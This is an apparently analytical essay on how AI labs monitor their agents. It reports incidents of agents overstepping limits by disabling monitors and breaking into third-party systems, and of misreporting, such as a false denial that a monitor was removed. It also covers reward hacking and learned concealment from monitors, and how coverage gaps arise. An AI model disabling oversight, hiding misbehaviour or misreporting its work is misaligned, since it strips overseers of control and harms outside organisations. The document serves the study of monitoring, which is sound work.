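The researcher had asked the agent to create evaluation tasks from feedback employees had posted on Slack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that the agent at first decided, correctly, that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent helping it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and silenced them, so the monitor kept recording findings but no longer alerted anyone. The agent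 told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

On October 6, an employee asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to move some software to a new setup. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra passed the work to a helper with a looser version of this requirement, and both Astra and the helper then treated the monitor as optional. The new setup had no monitor, but Astra didn't mention this when it reported that the work was finished. When the employee asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said no.

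After the first failure, an investigator could still use the log of findings to reconstruct what the monitor had detected, but the second would have left no such record. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent started a new workload with monitoring turned off. Monitoring every agent that employees use therefore doesn't guarantee that the workloads those agents start are monitored too.

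Neither October case harmed anyone outside the company, and OpenAI gave neither its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team. Neither agent was stopped automatically. The ratings make sense as a measure of immediate damage. But removing a monitor also increases the damage a later failure could do before anyone notices, so there is good reason to treat the removal as urgent even when nothing else has gone wrong.

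OpenAI requires a system called Auto-Review for all internal Codex use, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. If Auto-Review was running in these cases, it let the changes through. OpenAI has now instructed it to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require evidence that each category of workload has adequate monitoring. The new instructions should help prevent the same mistake, but the evidence requirement is more promising because it doesn't rely on a reviewer noticing the agent's decision.

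OpenAI says "we don’t yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may specifically tend to evade it. OpenAI plans to investigate with paired evaluations, by rerunning agents from the same point and by examining the models' activations. For example, a paired evaluation could give an agent the same job twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an equally inconvenient but harmless component. If the agent removed both equally often, carelessness would be the more likely explanation.

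Carelessness explains why Astra removed the monitor better than it explains why Astra then gave the employee a false answer. An agent that merely thought the monitor was unnecessary could have said so when asked. The false answer shows that asking the agent is a poor way to check that monitoring is still on. It doesn't prove that Astra wanted to escape oversight, since models also misreport ordinary work.

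### Could an internal agent establish itself unnoticed?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers the more serious possibility of a rogue deployment, which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The workloads that OpenAI's agents started without monitoring don't clearly meet this definition, since they may have been part of work an employee had requested.

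For METR's assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether internal agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them.

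METR did not find that a rogue deployment had happened. Its conclusion also applies only to models from February and March, and it expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining a rogue deployment within months. The models in OpenAI's October cases are newer than the ones METR tested. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The four companies could redact private information or withdraw without public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant. The companies couldn't veto the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. The report is still better evidence than a company's own account, but readers can't use it to rank the companies because METR avoided inviting such comparisons.

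### The case for lighter rules inside the company

Developers have some good reasons to restrict their staff less than their customers. They know who their employees are, can control their access and can discipline them for misuse. A biologist hired to test a model's dangerous knowledge can't do the job if the model refuses every question.

Trust in employees justifies relaxing the checks on misuse, but it has little bearing on misalignment. None of OpenAI's published cases required a malicious employee. The researcher who asked for no Slack messages gave an instruction that the agent applied too broadly. Anthropic's millions of contractor chats also show that internal access extends beyond a small group of trusted specialists. Anyone who stole an employee's credentials would get whatever exemptions that employee had.

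Research is a stronger reason not to block agents' actions. OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. If a monitor stops every agent at the first suspicious step, researchers may never find out whether the agent would have corrected itself or done something worse. They also need examples of real failures to build better monitors and evaluations, as OpenAI did with the long-running model.

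After-the-fact monitoring preserves most of this evidence because it records the agent's actions without stopping it. This makes it better than no monitoring for research that needs an unrestricted model. It can't prevent the first harmful act, so the experiment also needs an environment with no valuable credentials and no route to outside systems. The long-running model escaped its sandbox, which is a good reason to keep such exemptions narrow and to have someone available to stop the job.

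The importance of privacy is easy to underrate. An employee may tell an agent about an illness, a complaint against a manager or doubts about the company's safety practices. If managers could browse these conversations, employees would have a reason to switch to a tool the company doesn't monitor. A developer can reduce this risk by having an automated monitor scan every conversation and a small team, separate from the employee's managers, read only the ones it flags. Each false alarm would still expose an innocent conversation to a reviewer.

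The privacy argument is weaker for what an agent does than for what an employee tells it. A company already has good reason to record who changes its code or starts a job on its cluster, and it needs to record an agent's actions at least as thoroughly. The company could exclude an employee's private conversation with an agent from human review and still examine every change the agent made to the monitors.

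## Training runs and evaluations as unmonitored surfaces

A model can damage other people's systems before any customer or employee has used it for work. Developers train and test agents by letting models operate tools, often for hours, and those tools can have real effects even when the task is an exercise.

Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, the method behind reinforcement fine-tuning. The model attempts many tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser, and training reinforces whatever scores well. An evaluation works similarly but doesn't change the model's weights. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run with internet access couldn't find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, using a stranger's access token that was already exposed online. The agent was acting on an outside company's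 systems, though nobody had asked it to, which made the training run a deployment surface like any other.

### Why isolation took the place of a monitor

Developers have a good reason to relax safeguards during some tests. An evaluation of hacking ability should measure what the model can do, but if a classifier blocks the dangerous steps, the score partly reflects how well the classifier works. OpenAI uses such scores to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It made the tests safe by running them in sandboxes cut off from the internet. If the model cannot reach anything valuable, there is little need to monitor it while it works.

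This justifies turning off a monitor that blocks actions, but not one that reviews them afterward, which wouldn't change the score. Cost and false alarms are better reasons to do without the second kind. A hacking test consists of attacks, so the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on the equipment running the test. OpenAI's own explanation is that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on coding agents used by staff and given less attention to research workloads.

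OpenAI ran the July evaluations in a sandbox but had no monitor for misalignment. It later concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It also said that it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

### What OpenAI was testing in July

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model that carried out most of the break-in. The set includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

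| Check | Status on these evaluations |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | Off, to measure the models' full ability |
| Auto-Review and the standing instructions used in products | Not in use |
| Misalignment monitor | Not active |
| Isolation from the internet | On |
| Security monitoring of the research infrastructure | On |

The agents were also under more pressure to misbehave than they would have been in a product. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than customers' agents can, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join an unauthorized message board where agents exchanged help. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An evaluation meant to find the limit of a model's ability will always include tasks it can't do by permitted means, which is a strong reason to monitor such tests more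 closely than ordinary use.

### The warnings before the breach

The activity began well before July, with agents in training leaving their first message for one another on May 12. On May 26, some reached the internet from environments that should have been isolated, and an internal team noticed around that time. The leaders who handled the next incident did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is therefore only partly right to conclude that OpenAI knew about the problem in late May.

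On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't say why. The alert may have been easy to dismiss because a hacking test would be expected to produce suspicious network activity.

The agents used a shared internal service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and by just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

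OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, which may help explain why it restarted the test so quickly. Fixing a vulnerability is usually enough when the vulnerability is the main problem. Here the models were also searching for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI restarted the test without a monitor that would detect this.

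The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for answers to the test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Scientific American reports that the company said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

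OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about unusual use of internal credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

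The test had no misalignment monitor. One might have caught the agents' plans much earlier, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop the test on June 27 and chose to let it continue, so a monitor would have helped only if its alerts had changed that decision.

### Bad behavior that training rewarded

Cheating that goes unnoticed during training can also change the model. When an agent cheats in training and gets a high score, training makes it more likely to cheat again, whereas cheating by a customer's agent doesn't change the weights.

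OpenAI found that in one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had also risen sharply. The model had trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so it had some practice at this kind of behavior before the July evaluation.

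A monitor on that run could have shown the trend while OpenAI still had time to repair the tasks. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company now tracks misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning for this purpose. A rising rate of flags can be informative even if no single attempt is serious enough to warrant an urgent alert.

OpenAI also tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software it uses for its Codex product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI checked. These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest that it already had useful protections and hadn't applied them to research. Some could probably stay on during a hacking test, because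 an instruction to leave other systems alone shouldn't prevent a model from showing that it can break into its assigned target.

### OpenAI's replay

OpenAI has since tested its new monitors on the recorded activity and described the result in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), the post that also set out its expanded monitoring system. Diario TI reports that in this replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

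The result is encouraging, since these monitors read the kind of evidence that nobody was reading in July. But the 30 minutes probably weren't counted from the agents' first internet access. OpenAI's timeline puts the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Thirty hours before that is late on July 9, the night when OpenAI says the escape happened. The agents had already reached the internet early on July 8, about three days before the breach, and OpenAI would be unlikely to describe three days' warning as "more than 30 hours." Either the replay didn't cover the earlier access, or the monitors didn't alert anyone to it, or OpenAI didn't count it as leaving the sandbox.

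OpenAI also knew what it was looking for. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, for its reviews of past training, it improved its monitor's ability to recognize the types of behavior seen in the incident. If the monitors in the replay had the same improvements, their success shows that they can recognize this incident, but it is much weaker evidence that they would recognize a different one.

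The replay also gives no false-alarm rate. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehavior in one transcript is different from raising a useful alert across millions. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts a week and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a week and would have to find the real alert among them. A more convincing test would mix the recorded incident with many ordinary hacking evaluations and count every alarm.

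People would still have to respond to a warning. July 10 was a Friday, so a warning more than 30 hours before the breach would have given OpenAI's staff a full working day to act. But OpenAI pages staff about evaluations only during working hours, so if the agents had escaped on a Friday evening, the 30 hours would have passed before Monday. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, so the cases they cover would not depend on staff being at work.

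No outsider has published a check of the replay. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident in August, but briefly and with a narrow remit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period excludes the July 19 alert and every warning before the restart. Redwood Research adds that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their task. OpenAI could let outsiders run the replay themselves by giving them the recorded transcripts and the current monitors.

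### The September training incident

A real incident in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

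The monitors had to work without advance notice of what would happen, and staff responded during the run. This counts against Küsters' broader claim that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection. The episode also supports OpenAI's decision to stop relying on isolation alone, because containment had failed again only about two months after the July incident.

However, one detected escape doesn't establish a detection rate, because OpenAI can't report escapes that nobody has noticed. The incident also happened on the type of workload with the best staff coverage, and the same alert from an evaluation might have gone unanswered until morning.

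### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts of past tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that the tests could measure their ability. Anthropic attributes their internet access to a misconfiguration in an evaluation environment run by another company.

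Responsibility for monitoring is less clear when a developer tests a model in another company's environment. That company controls the network, while the developer knows the model and may be the only one able to read its reasoning. Each could reasonably assume the other would notice a problem, so they need to agree before the test on who watches the model and who can stop it.

Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access, but it missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the batch in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found no other cases of comparable severity. The first review missed the incident because Anthropic had not identified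 all the relevant transcripts, and a better monitor would not have fixed that.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4, this one from its own testing. Claude Mythos 5, again with its cyber safeguards off, took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation. Tests with internet access depend much more on someone watching the model and being able to stop it.

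Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly pausing some training and its own tests of those models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses limited the immediate risk, but a developer can't stop testing for long without losing the information it needs to release a model safely.

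### How long detection took

The table compares the cases with known delays, including the false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

| Case | Start | Detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training run | September 2026 | Misalignment monitor | Within 15 minutes |
| OpenAI, replay of the July incident | Agents leave the sandbox | New misalignment monitors, in simulation | About 30 minutes |
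| Hugging Face, breach of its systems | July 11 | Its own investigation; access cut on July 13 | About two and a half days until access was cut |
| OpenAI, July evaluations | Internet access on July 8 | Security alert on July 19 | 11 days |
| Anthropic, false police report | July 18 | Found on September 28 | 72 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 evaluation | January 2026 | Transcript review in August | About seven months |

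The shortest delays are in the cases where a misalignment monitor was reading the agent's activity as it happened, or would have been reading it. The differences are far too large to come only from how the companies measured the delays. But the table isn't a fair ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's 11-day delay ends with an alert that the company didn't connect to Hugging Face until the next day, and it would be longer if counted from the internet access in May. Anthropic's seven-month delay ends with a search of old transcripts that another company might never have carried out, which would have left it with no long delay to report.

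Hugging Face discovered the attack and shut it down before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had only the traces the agents left on its systems. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, commands and reasoning, but it wasn't examining them for signs of misalignment.

### Training a model to hide from the monitor

Lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor recognizes cheating in its reasoning may teach the model to stop writing about cheating while it continues to cheat. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed agents doing this.

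A simplified example shows why. Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and cheating always works. The monitor flags every attempt in which the model writes that it is cheating, but only 10% of those in which it cheats without saying so. If the developer gives flagged attempts a reward of zero, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Reward unchanged | Flagged attempts get zero |
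|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With the penalty, concealed cheating earns more than four times as much reward as honest work, so training pushes the model toward it. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model has improved. Without the penalty, cheating is still rewarded, but hiding it earns nothing extra. No developer has a perfect monitor, which would avoid the problem because concealed cheating would also earn zero.

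OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training attempt triggers the misalignment monitor. It also keeps the attempt in the training data. If it removed the attempt, the model would learn only from attempts the monitor had missed, which would again favor concealment. The monitor runs separately from training, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish.

Under this policy, the developer knowingly lets training reward some bad behavior. This can lead to incidents like the one in July, which followed an increase in infrastructure probing. OpenAI has to reduce the cheating in other ways, such as repairing the task so that the shortcut no longer works. In the example, if cheating stopped producing a solution, both kinds of cheating would earn no reward and honest work would earn the most. These repairs are slow, and OpenAI admits it can't ensure that every problem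 in a large training run is solvable as intended.

OpenAI's August plan also includes reward models that identify and discourage misaligned behavior during training. These could bring the problem back, depending on what they score. If they score the reasoning, they give the model being trained a direct incentive to change what it writes. If they score only its actions, the incentive is weaker, although the model could still learn to make harmful actions look harmless. The plan doesn't make clear which they score.

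Some pressure to hide misbehavior remains even if flags don't affect rewards. OpenAI uses the flags to help decide whether to continue or change a training run. If it repeatedly abandons runs with many flags and keeps those with few, it may select models that hide their misbehavior well. This pressure is probably much weaker than pressure from rewards, because a company makes relatively few such decisions, while training adjusts the model after huge numbers of attempts. The risk doesn't justify ignoring the flags, but it is a good reason to use methods that don't rely on the model's reasoning to check any run that suddenly looks clean.

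A company can also break its own rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that it had unintentionally scored the chains of thought of several of its most advanced models during reinforcement learning. The reviewer was glad OpenAI published the finding but wanted companies to have practices that reliably prevent such mistakes before they affect models in training and use. One simple check would be to sample attempts before each run, replace the reasoning with different text and confirm that the reward stays the same.

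## Listing the surfaces and measuring coverage

Anthropic's first search for evaluation incidents missed one because the company hadn't identified all the relevant transcripts. Monitoring can fail in the same way, since nobody can connect a monitor to a surface they don't know exists. A company therefore needs to maintain an inventory of its surfaces, listing the owner, model, permissions and monitoring status of each. It also needs to measure coverage, because a working monitor may still read only a small part of a surface's activity.

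### Declaring surfaces and discovering them

The simplest way to build an inventory is to have each team declare the models it uses. The team behind a customer-support agent knows what the agent is for, which records it can open and who should answer an alert, and no log contains all of this. But people forget old experiments, leave the company or don't realize that an AI feature in software they bought counts. They also have a mild incentive not to declare a surface, because doing so usually means filling in a form and perhaps waiting for a security review.

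The other way to list surfaces is to look for the traces they leave. If an API key was used for 40,000 requests last week, some program is using it, whether or not anyone declared that program. Several programs may share one key, though, so a company can have more surfaces than keys. Bills show paid use in departments that never spoke to the security team, but a model running on the company's own computers produces no separate bill. Gateway logs show which programs call which models and how often, but only for programs that go through the gateway. Network records can fill part of that gap by showing connections to a model provider's servers, although they rarely show what a program was doing.

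Discovery from logs finds surfaces that people forgot to declare, but it can't show what they are for. A company needs both discovery and declarations, and somebody has to ask the owner about every surface that appears only in the logs.

Sometimes a company discovers an unmonitored surface only after an agent causes damage there. rud.is recounts a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI, and discovered the gap only because a helper agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. A search of AI logs would not have found this surface, but the cluster's job records might have, which is a good reason to search sources unrelated to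 AI too.

An annual survey is also too slow for companies whose agents start their own workloads. It would be better if the system that launches jobs added each one to the inventory. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload, according to Help Net Security. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This requirement will depend on a good inventory, because a workload outside the listed categories will have no safety case.

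### What an entry needs

The table shows an entry for an invented agent that handles refunds at an online shop.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer and a deputy | Somebody can answer questions about it |
| Model | Exact version, with any fine-tuning | Test results apply only to the version tested |
| Route | API, with the key's identifier | Staff can match the entry to logs and bills |
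| Who can start it | Support staff and a nightly scheduled job | Shows when no person is present |
| Tools and permissions | Reads orders; issues refunds up to $200 | Limits the damage from one action |
| Records | Messages and tool calls, for 30 days | Shows what an investigator could reconstruct |
| Monitor | After the fact; reads messages and tool calls | Shows what evidence the monitor receives |
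| Coverage | All traffic eligible; 96% reviewed last month | Separates the configuration from the result |
| Response | Support manager, 9 a.m. to 6 p.m.; can disable the key | Exposes hours when nobody can act |
| Last test | The date a planted test case last raised an alert | Shows that the monitor still works |

The last field is easy to leave out because it takes continuing work, but a case at Anthropic shows why it matters. Anthropic's contractor chats ran for eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped Anthropic's systems from logging flags. Anyone who checked the log would have seen no flags, just as they would if the traffic were harmless.

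About 50,000 people had access through this route, and only the outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An inventory entry reading "classifiers: on" would have been wrong the whole time. A monthly test with a planted harmful request would probably have exposed the gap in the first few weeks.

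### What the US government asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It calls for organizations to have a way to inventory their AI systems and to fund that work according to their risk priorities. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests recording items such as system documentation, incident response plans and contact details for the people responsible, and recommends making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory. The framework leaves organizations to find unreported systems themselves.

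Federal agencies have a firmer duty to list their uses of AI. An executive order of December 2020 required most of them to do so every year and to publish the list where possible, and White House guidance from April 2025 kept the annual requirement. These inventories count use cases, such as sorting benefit claims, not surfaces. An agency might sort claims through a chat app, a batch job and an agent with access to its database, and a single entry could cover all three. The public could see from that entry what the agency does with AI, but a security team couldn't use it to work out where to put a monitor.

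The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the inventories in December 2023. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and some of the entries were not AI.

That audit is too old to measure today's inventories, but it is still evidence that a legal duty to keep a list doesn't make the list accurate. The faults GAO described were also the easier ones to find, because an auditor reading an inventory can see a blank field but not a system that nobody entered.

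### Estimating what is missing from both lists

Comparing the list of surfaces that teams declare with a list found by searching logs and bills gives a rough idea of how many surfaces are missing from both. Suppose teams declare 120 surfaces, the search finds 90, and 72 appear on both lists.

| | Discovered | Not discovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Not declared | 18 | 12 (estimated) | 30 |
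| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

Of the 90 discovered surfaces, teams had declared 72, or 80%. If teams declared the same proportion of all surfaces, then the 120 declared surfaces are 80% of a total of 120 × 90 / 72 = 150. The two lists together contain 138 different surfaces, so about 12 appear on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

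The known mismatches are useful even without the estimate. The 18 discovered but undeclared surfaces need owners. The 48 declared but undiscovered surfaces need to be checked, because some may be out of use and others may run where the search can't reach. A monitor attached to the gateway would probably also miss the ones the search can't reach.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a surface's chance of being on one doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. This assumption often fails because surfaces that are easy to find one way tend to be easy to find the other way. A large official product has an owner who fills in forms, its own API key and a line in the budget, while a researcher's weekend experiment may have none of these.

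The error can be very large. Suppose a company has 100 prominent surfaces. Teams declare all of them, and the search discovers 70. The company also has 200 obscure surfaces, each with a 10% chance of being declared and an independent 10% chance of being discovered. On average, teams declare 20 of the obscure surfaces, the search discovers 20, and two are on both lists. The totals are then 120 declared, 90 discovered and 72 on both, as before. But the company has 300 surfaces, and 162 are on neither list.

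The estimate can also come out too high if the search concentrates on places where teams rarely declare anything, because the lists then overlap less. Poor matching has the same effect. If eight surfaces have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the apparent overlap falls from 72 to 64 and the estimated total rises to about 169. Even with perfect matching and independent lists, the true total could be anywhere from about 140 to 160, because the overlap varies by chance.

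Prominent surfaces are usually easier to find by both methods, so 12 is probably a minimum. A company could improve the estimate by calculating it separately for official products and experiments, because surfaces within each group are more alike.

A company that runs its own models has a better check. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR recommends keeping careful accounts of all inference (running a model to produce output) and comparing them with the monitor's own logs. Suppose the company's models produce 50 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a month, while the monitor's logs and an approved list of exceptions account for 47 billion. The source of the remaining 3 billion, or 6%, is unexplained.

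This comparison needs a complete total, but it doesn't need two independent lists. The total is easiest to get from the machines that run the models. A customer who buys access can use the provider's bill, but only for the accounts it knows about. The comparison gives a volume of text rather than a number of surfaces, so staff still have to trace the 3 billion tokens to their source.

### The chance of catching a harmful action

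A complete inventory still leaves open how much harmful activity the monitors catch. Three shares determine this. The first is the share of activity that is eligible, meaning that the company has configured its system to review it. The second is the share of eligible activity that a monitor does review, which may be lower because of faults or overload. The third is the detection rate, the share of harmful activity that the monitor recognizes when it reviews it. The chance of catching a harmful action is the product:

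**eligible share × reviewed share × detection rate**

If 85% of activity is eligible, 90% of that is reviewed and the detection rate is 80%, the chance of detecting a harmful action is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.61. The company therefore misses 39% of harmful actions, even though each figure sounds fairly good on its own. Of every 100 harmful actions, 15 happen on ineligible surfaces, about nine are eligible but go unreviewed, and about 15 are reviewed but not detected.

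The breakdown shows where to spend money. Even a monitor that recognized everything it read would raise the overall chance of detection only to 76.5%, because it wouldn't read the rest of the activity. A company that reports only its monitor's detection rate may therefore look much safer than it is.

The detection rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful actions a monitor missed. Planted test cases give one estimate, though only for the kinds of harm the testers thought of. A random sample of unflagged activity gives another. Suppose the first layer of OpenAI's system correctly flags 40 real problems in a month and the model reviewer finds three more in its 5% sample of the rest. That suggests about 60 problems in all the unflagged traffic, so the first layer would be detecting only about 40 out of 100. With just three cases, the number missed could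 easily be anywhere from 12 to 175, but even the low figure would give OpenAI an estimate of missed problems, which a count of alerts doesn't include.

The first two shares in the formula should describe harmful activity, but companies usually measure them across all activity, which gives the same result only if harm is spread evenly. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview argues that its missing coverage works much like a fixed reduction in the detection rate, because the company doesn't expect the model to seek out the gaps. If so, multiplying the shares is reasonable. But the argument depends on the model's knowledge and goals, and it is weaker for a person who can choose where to misuse a model. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring would be somewhat less effective against misalignment that a well-informed human adversary had deliberately planted in the model.

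A monitor can also catch an action without stopping it. Google DeepMind's June plan proposes measuring coverage, detection and response time, according to Diario TI. Keeping response time separate from the formula makes sense, because an alert after ten minutes and one after ten days would count equally as catches.

### When 99% coverage misses most of the harm

Coverage by volume counts every action equally, so it can be high even when the most important surfaces are unmonitored. Suppose 99% of the actions a company's models take are coding suggestions that a programmer reads before using, and the company monitors all of them. The other 1% come from agents that can change the live systems its customers use, and no monitor covers them.

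| | Coding suggestions | Agents with live access |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per week | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Monitored | All | None |
| Harmful actions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average damage from each | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage per week | $9,900 | $100,000 |

The company can truthfully report 99% coverage, but 91% of the expected damage is in the other 1%. If its monitor blocks 80% of the harmful suggestions, it prevents about $7,900 of damage a week. Making the monitor perfect would prevent only another $2,000, whereas using the existing monitor on the agents would prevent another $80,000 if it worked equally well there.

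The result depends on numbers that a real company would have to guess. If the agents' actions were harmful only as often as the suggestions, the unmonitored 1% would account for about 9% of the expected damage. A company could choose its guesses to make almost any coverage figure look good. A more useful report would give coverage separately for each level of permission, such as reading files, changing files and changing live systems. A company knows what its agents have permission to do, even if it doesn't know how often they will do harm.

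### Why OpenAI's published figures differ

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. According to Cross, METR estimated in October that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic had been eligible for monitoring, as had roughly 75% to 94% of other agentic traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives the same range for the other traffic. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the estimates describe the system on and before July 21, and that OpenAI was expanding it at the time.

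These figures are consistent because each divides by a different total. Codex is a single product that OpenAI controls, so the company can build monitoring into it once and cover nearly everyone who uses it. The lower range concerns requests through the Responses API, where staff can write their own software around the model. Each new program could leave some activity unmonitored. OpenAI said in March that even the unmonitored 0.1% of coding traffic came mainly from custom or local setups.

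The choice of denominator also determines which gaps a coverage figure can reveal. Hacking evaluations are not ordinary coding work by staff, so OpenAI could have monitored every coding session in July and still had no misalignment monitor on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The monitor also didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when METR and Redwood began their exercise. Dividing monitored activity by all tool-using activity inside the company would have exposed both gaps.

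News reports can leave out restrictions on a figure's denominator. CNA describes the 75% to 94% as a share of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from those models, but Cross restricts it to traffic through the Responses API. The difference could be large. If the range did describe all of that internal agent traffic, and Codex made up half of it with 99.2% eligible, only about 51% to 89% of the remaining traffic would be eligible.

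The share of traffic eligible for monitoring also overstates the share actually reviewed. If a fault left a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unreviewed between May and July, as METR thought likely, monitors reviewed about 0.992 × 0.90, or 89%, of traffic in that period. The March figure may still have been accurate, since the estimate for this fault starts in May. But a company that measured coverage once in the spring and kept quoting the result would have been overstating its coverage by summer. OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before METR and Redwood arrived, and they fixed it during the exercise.

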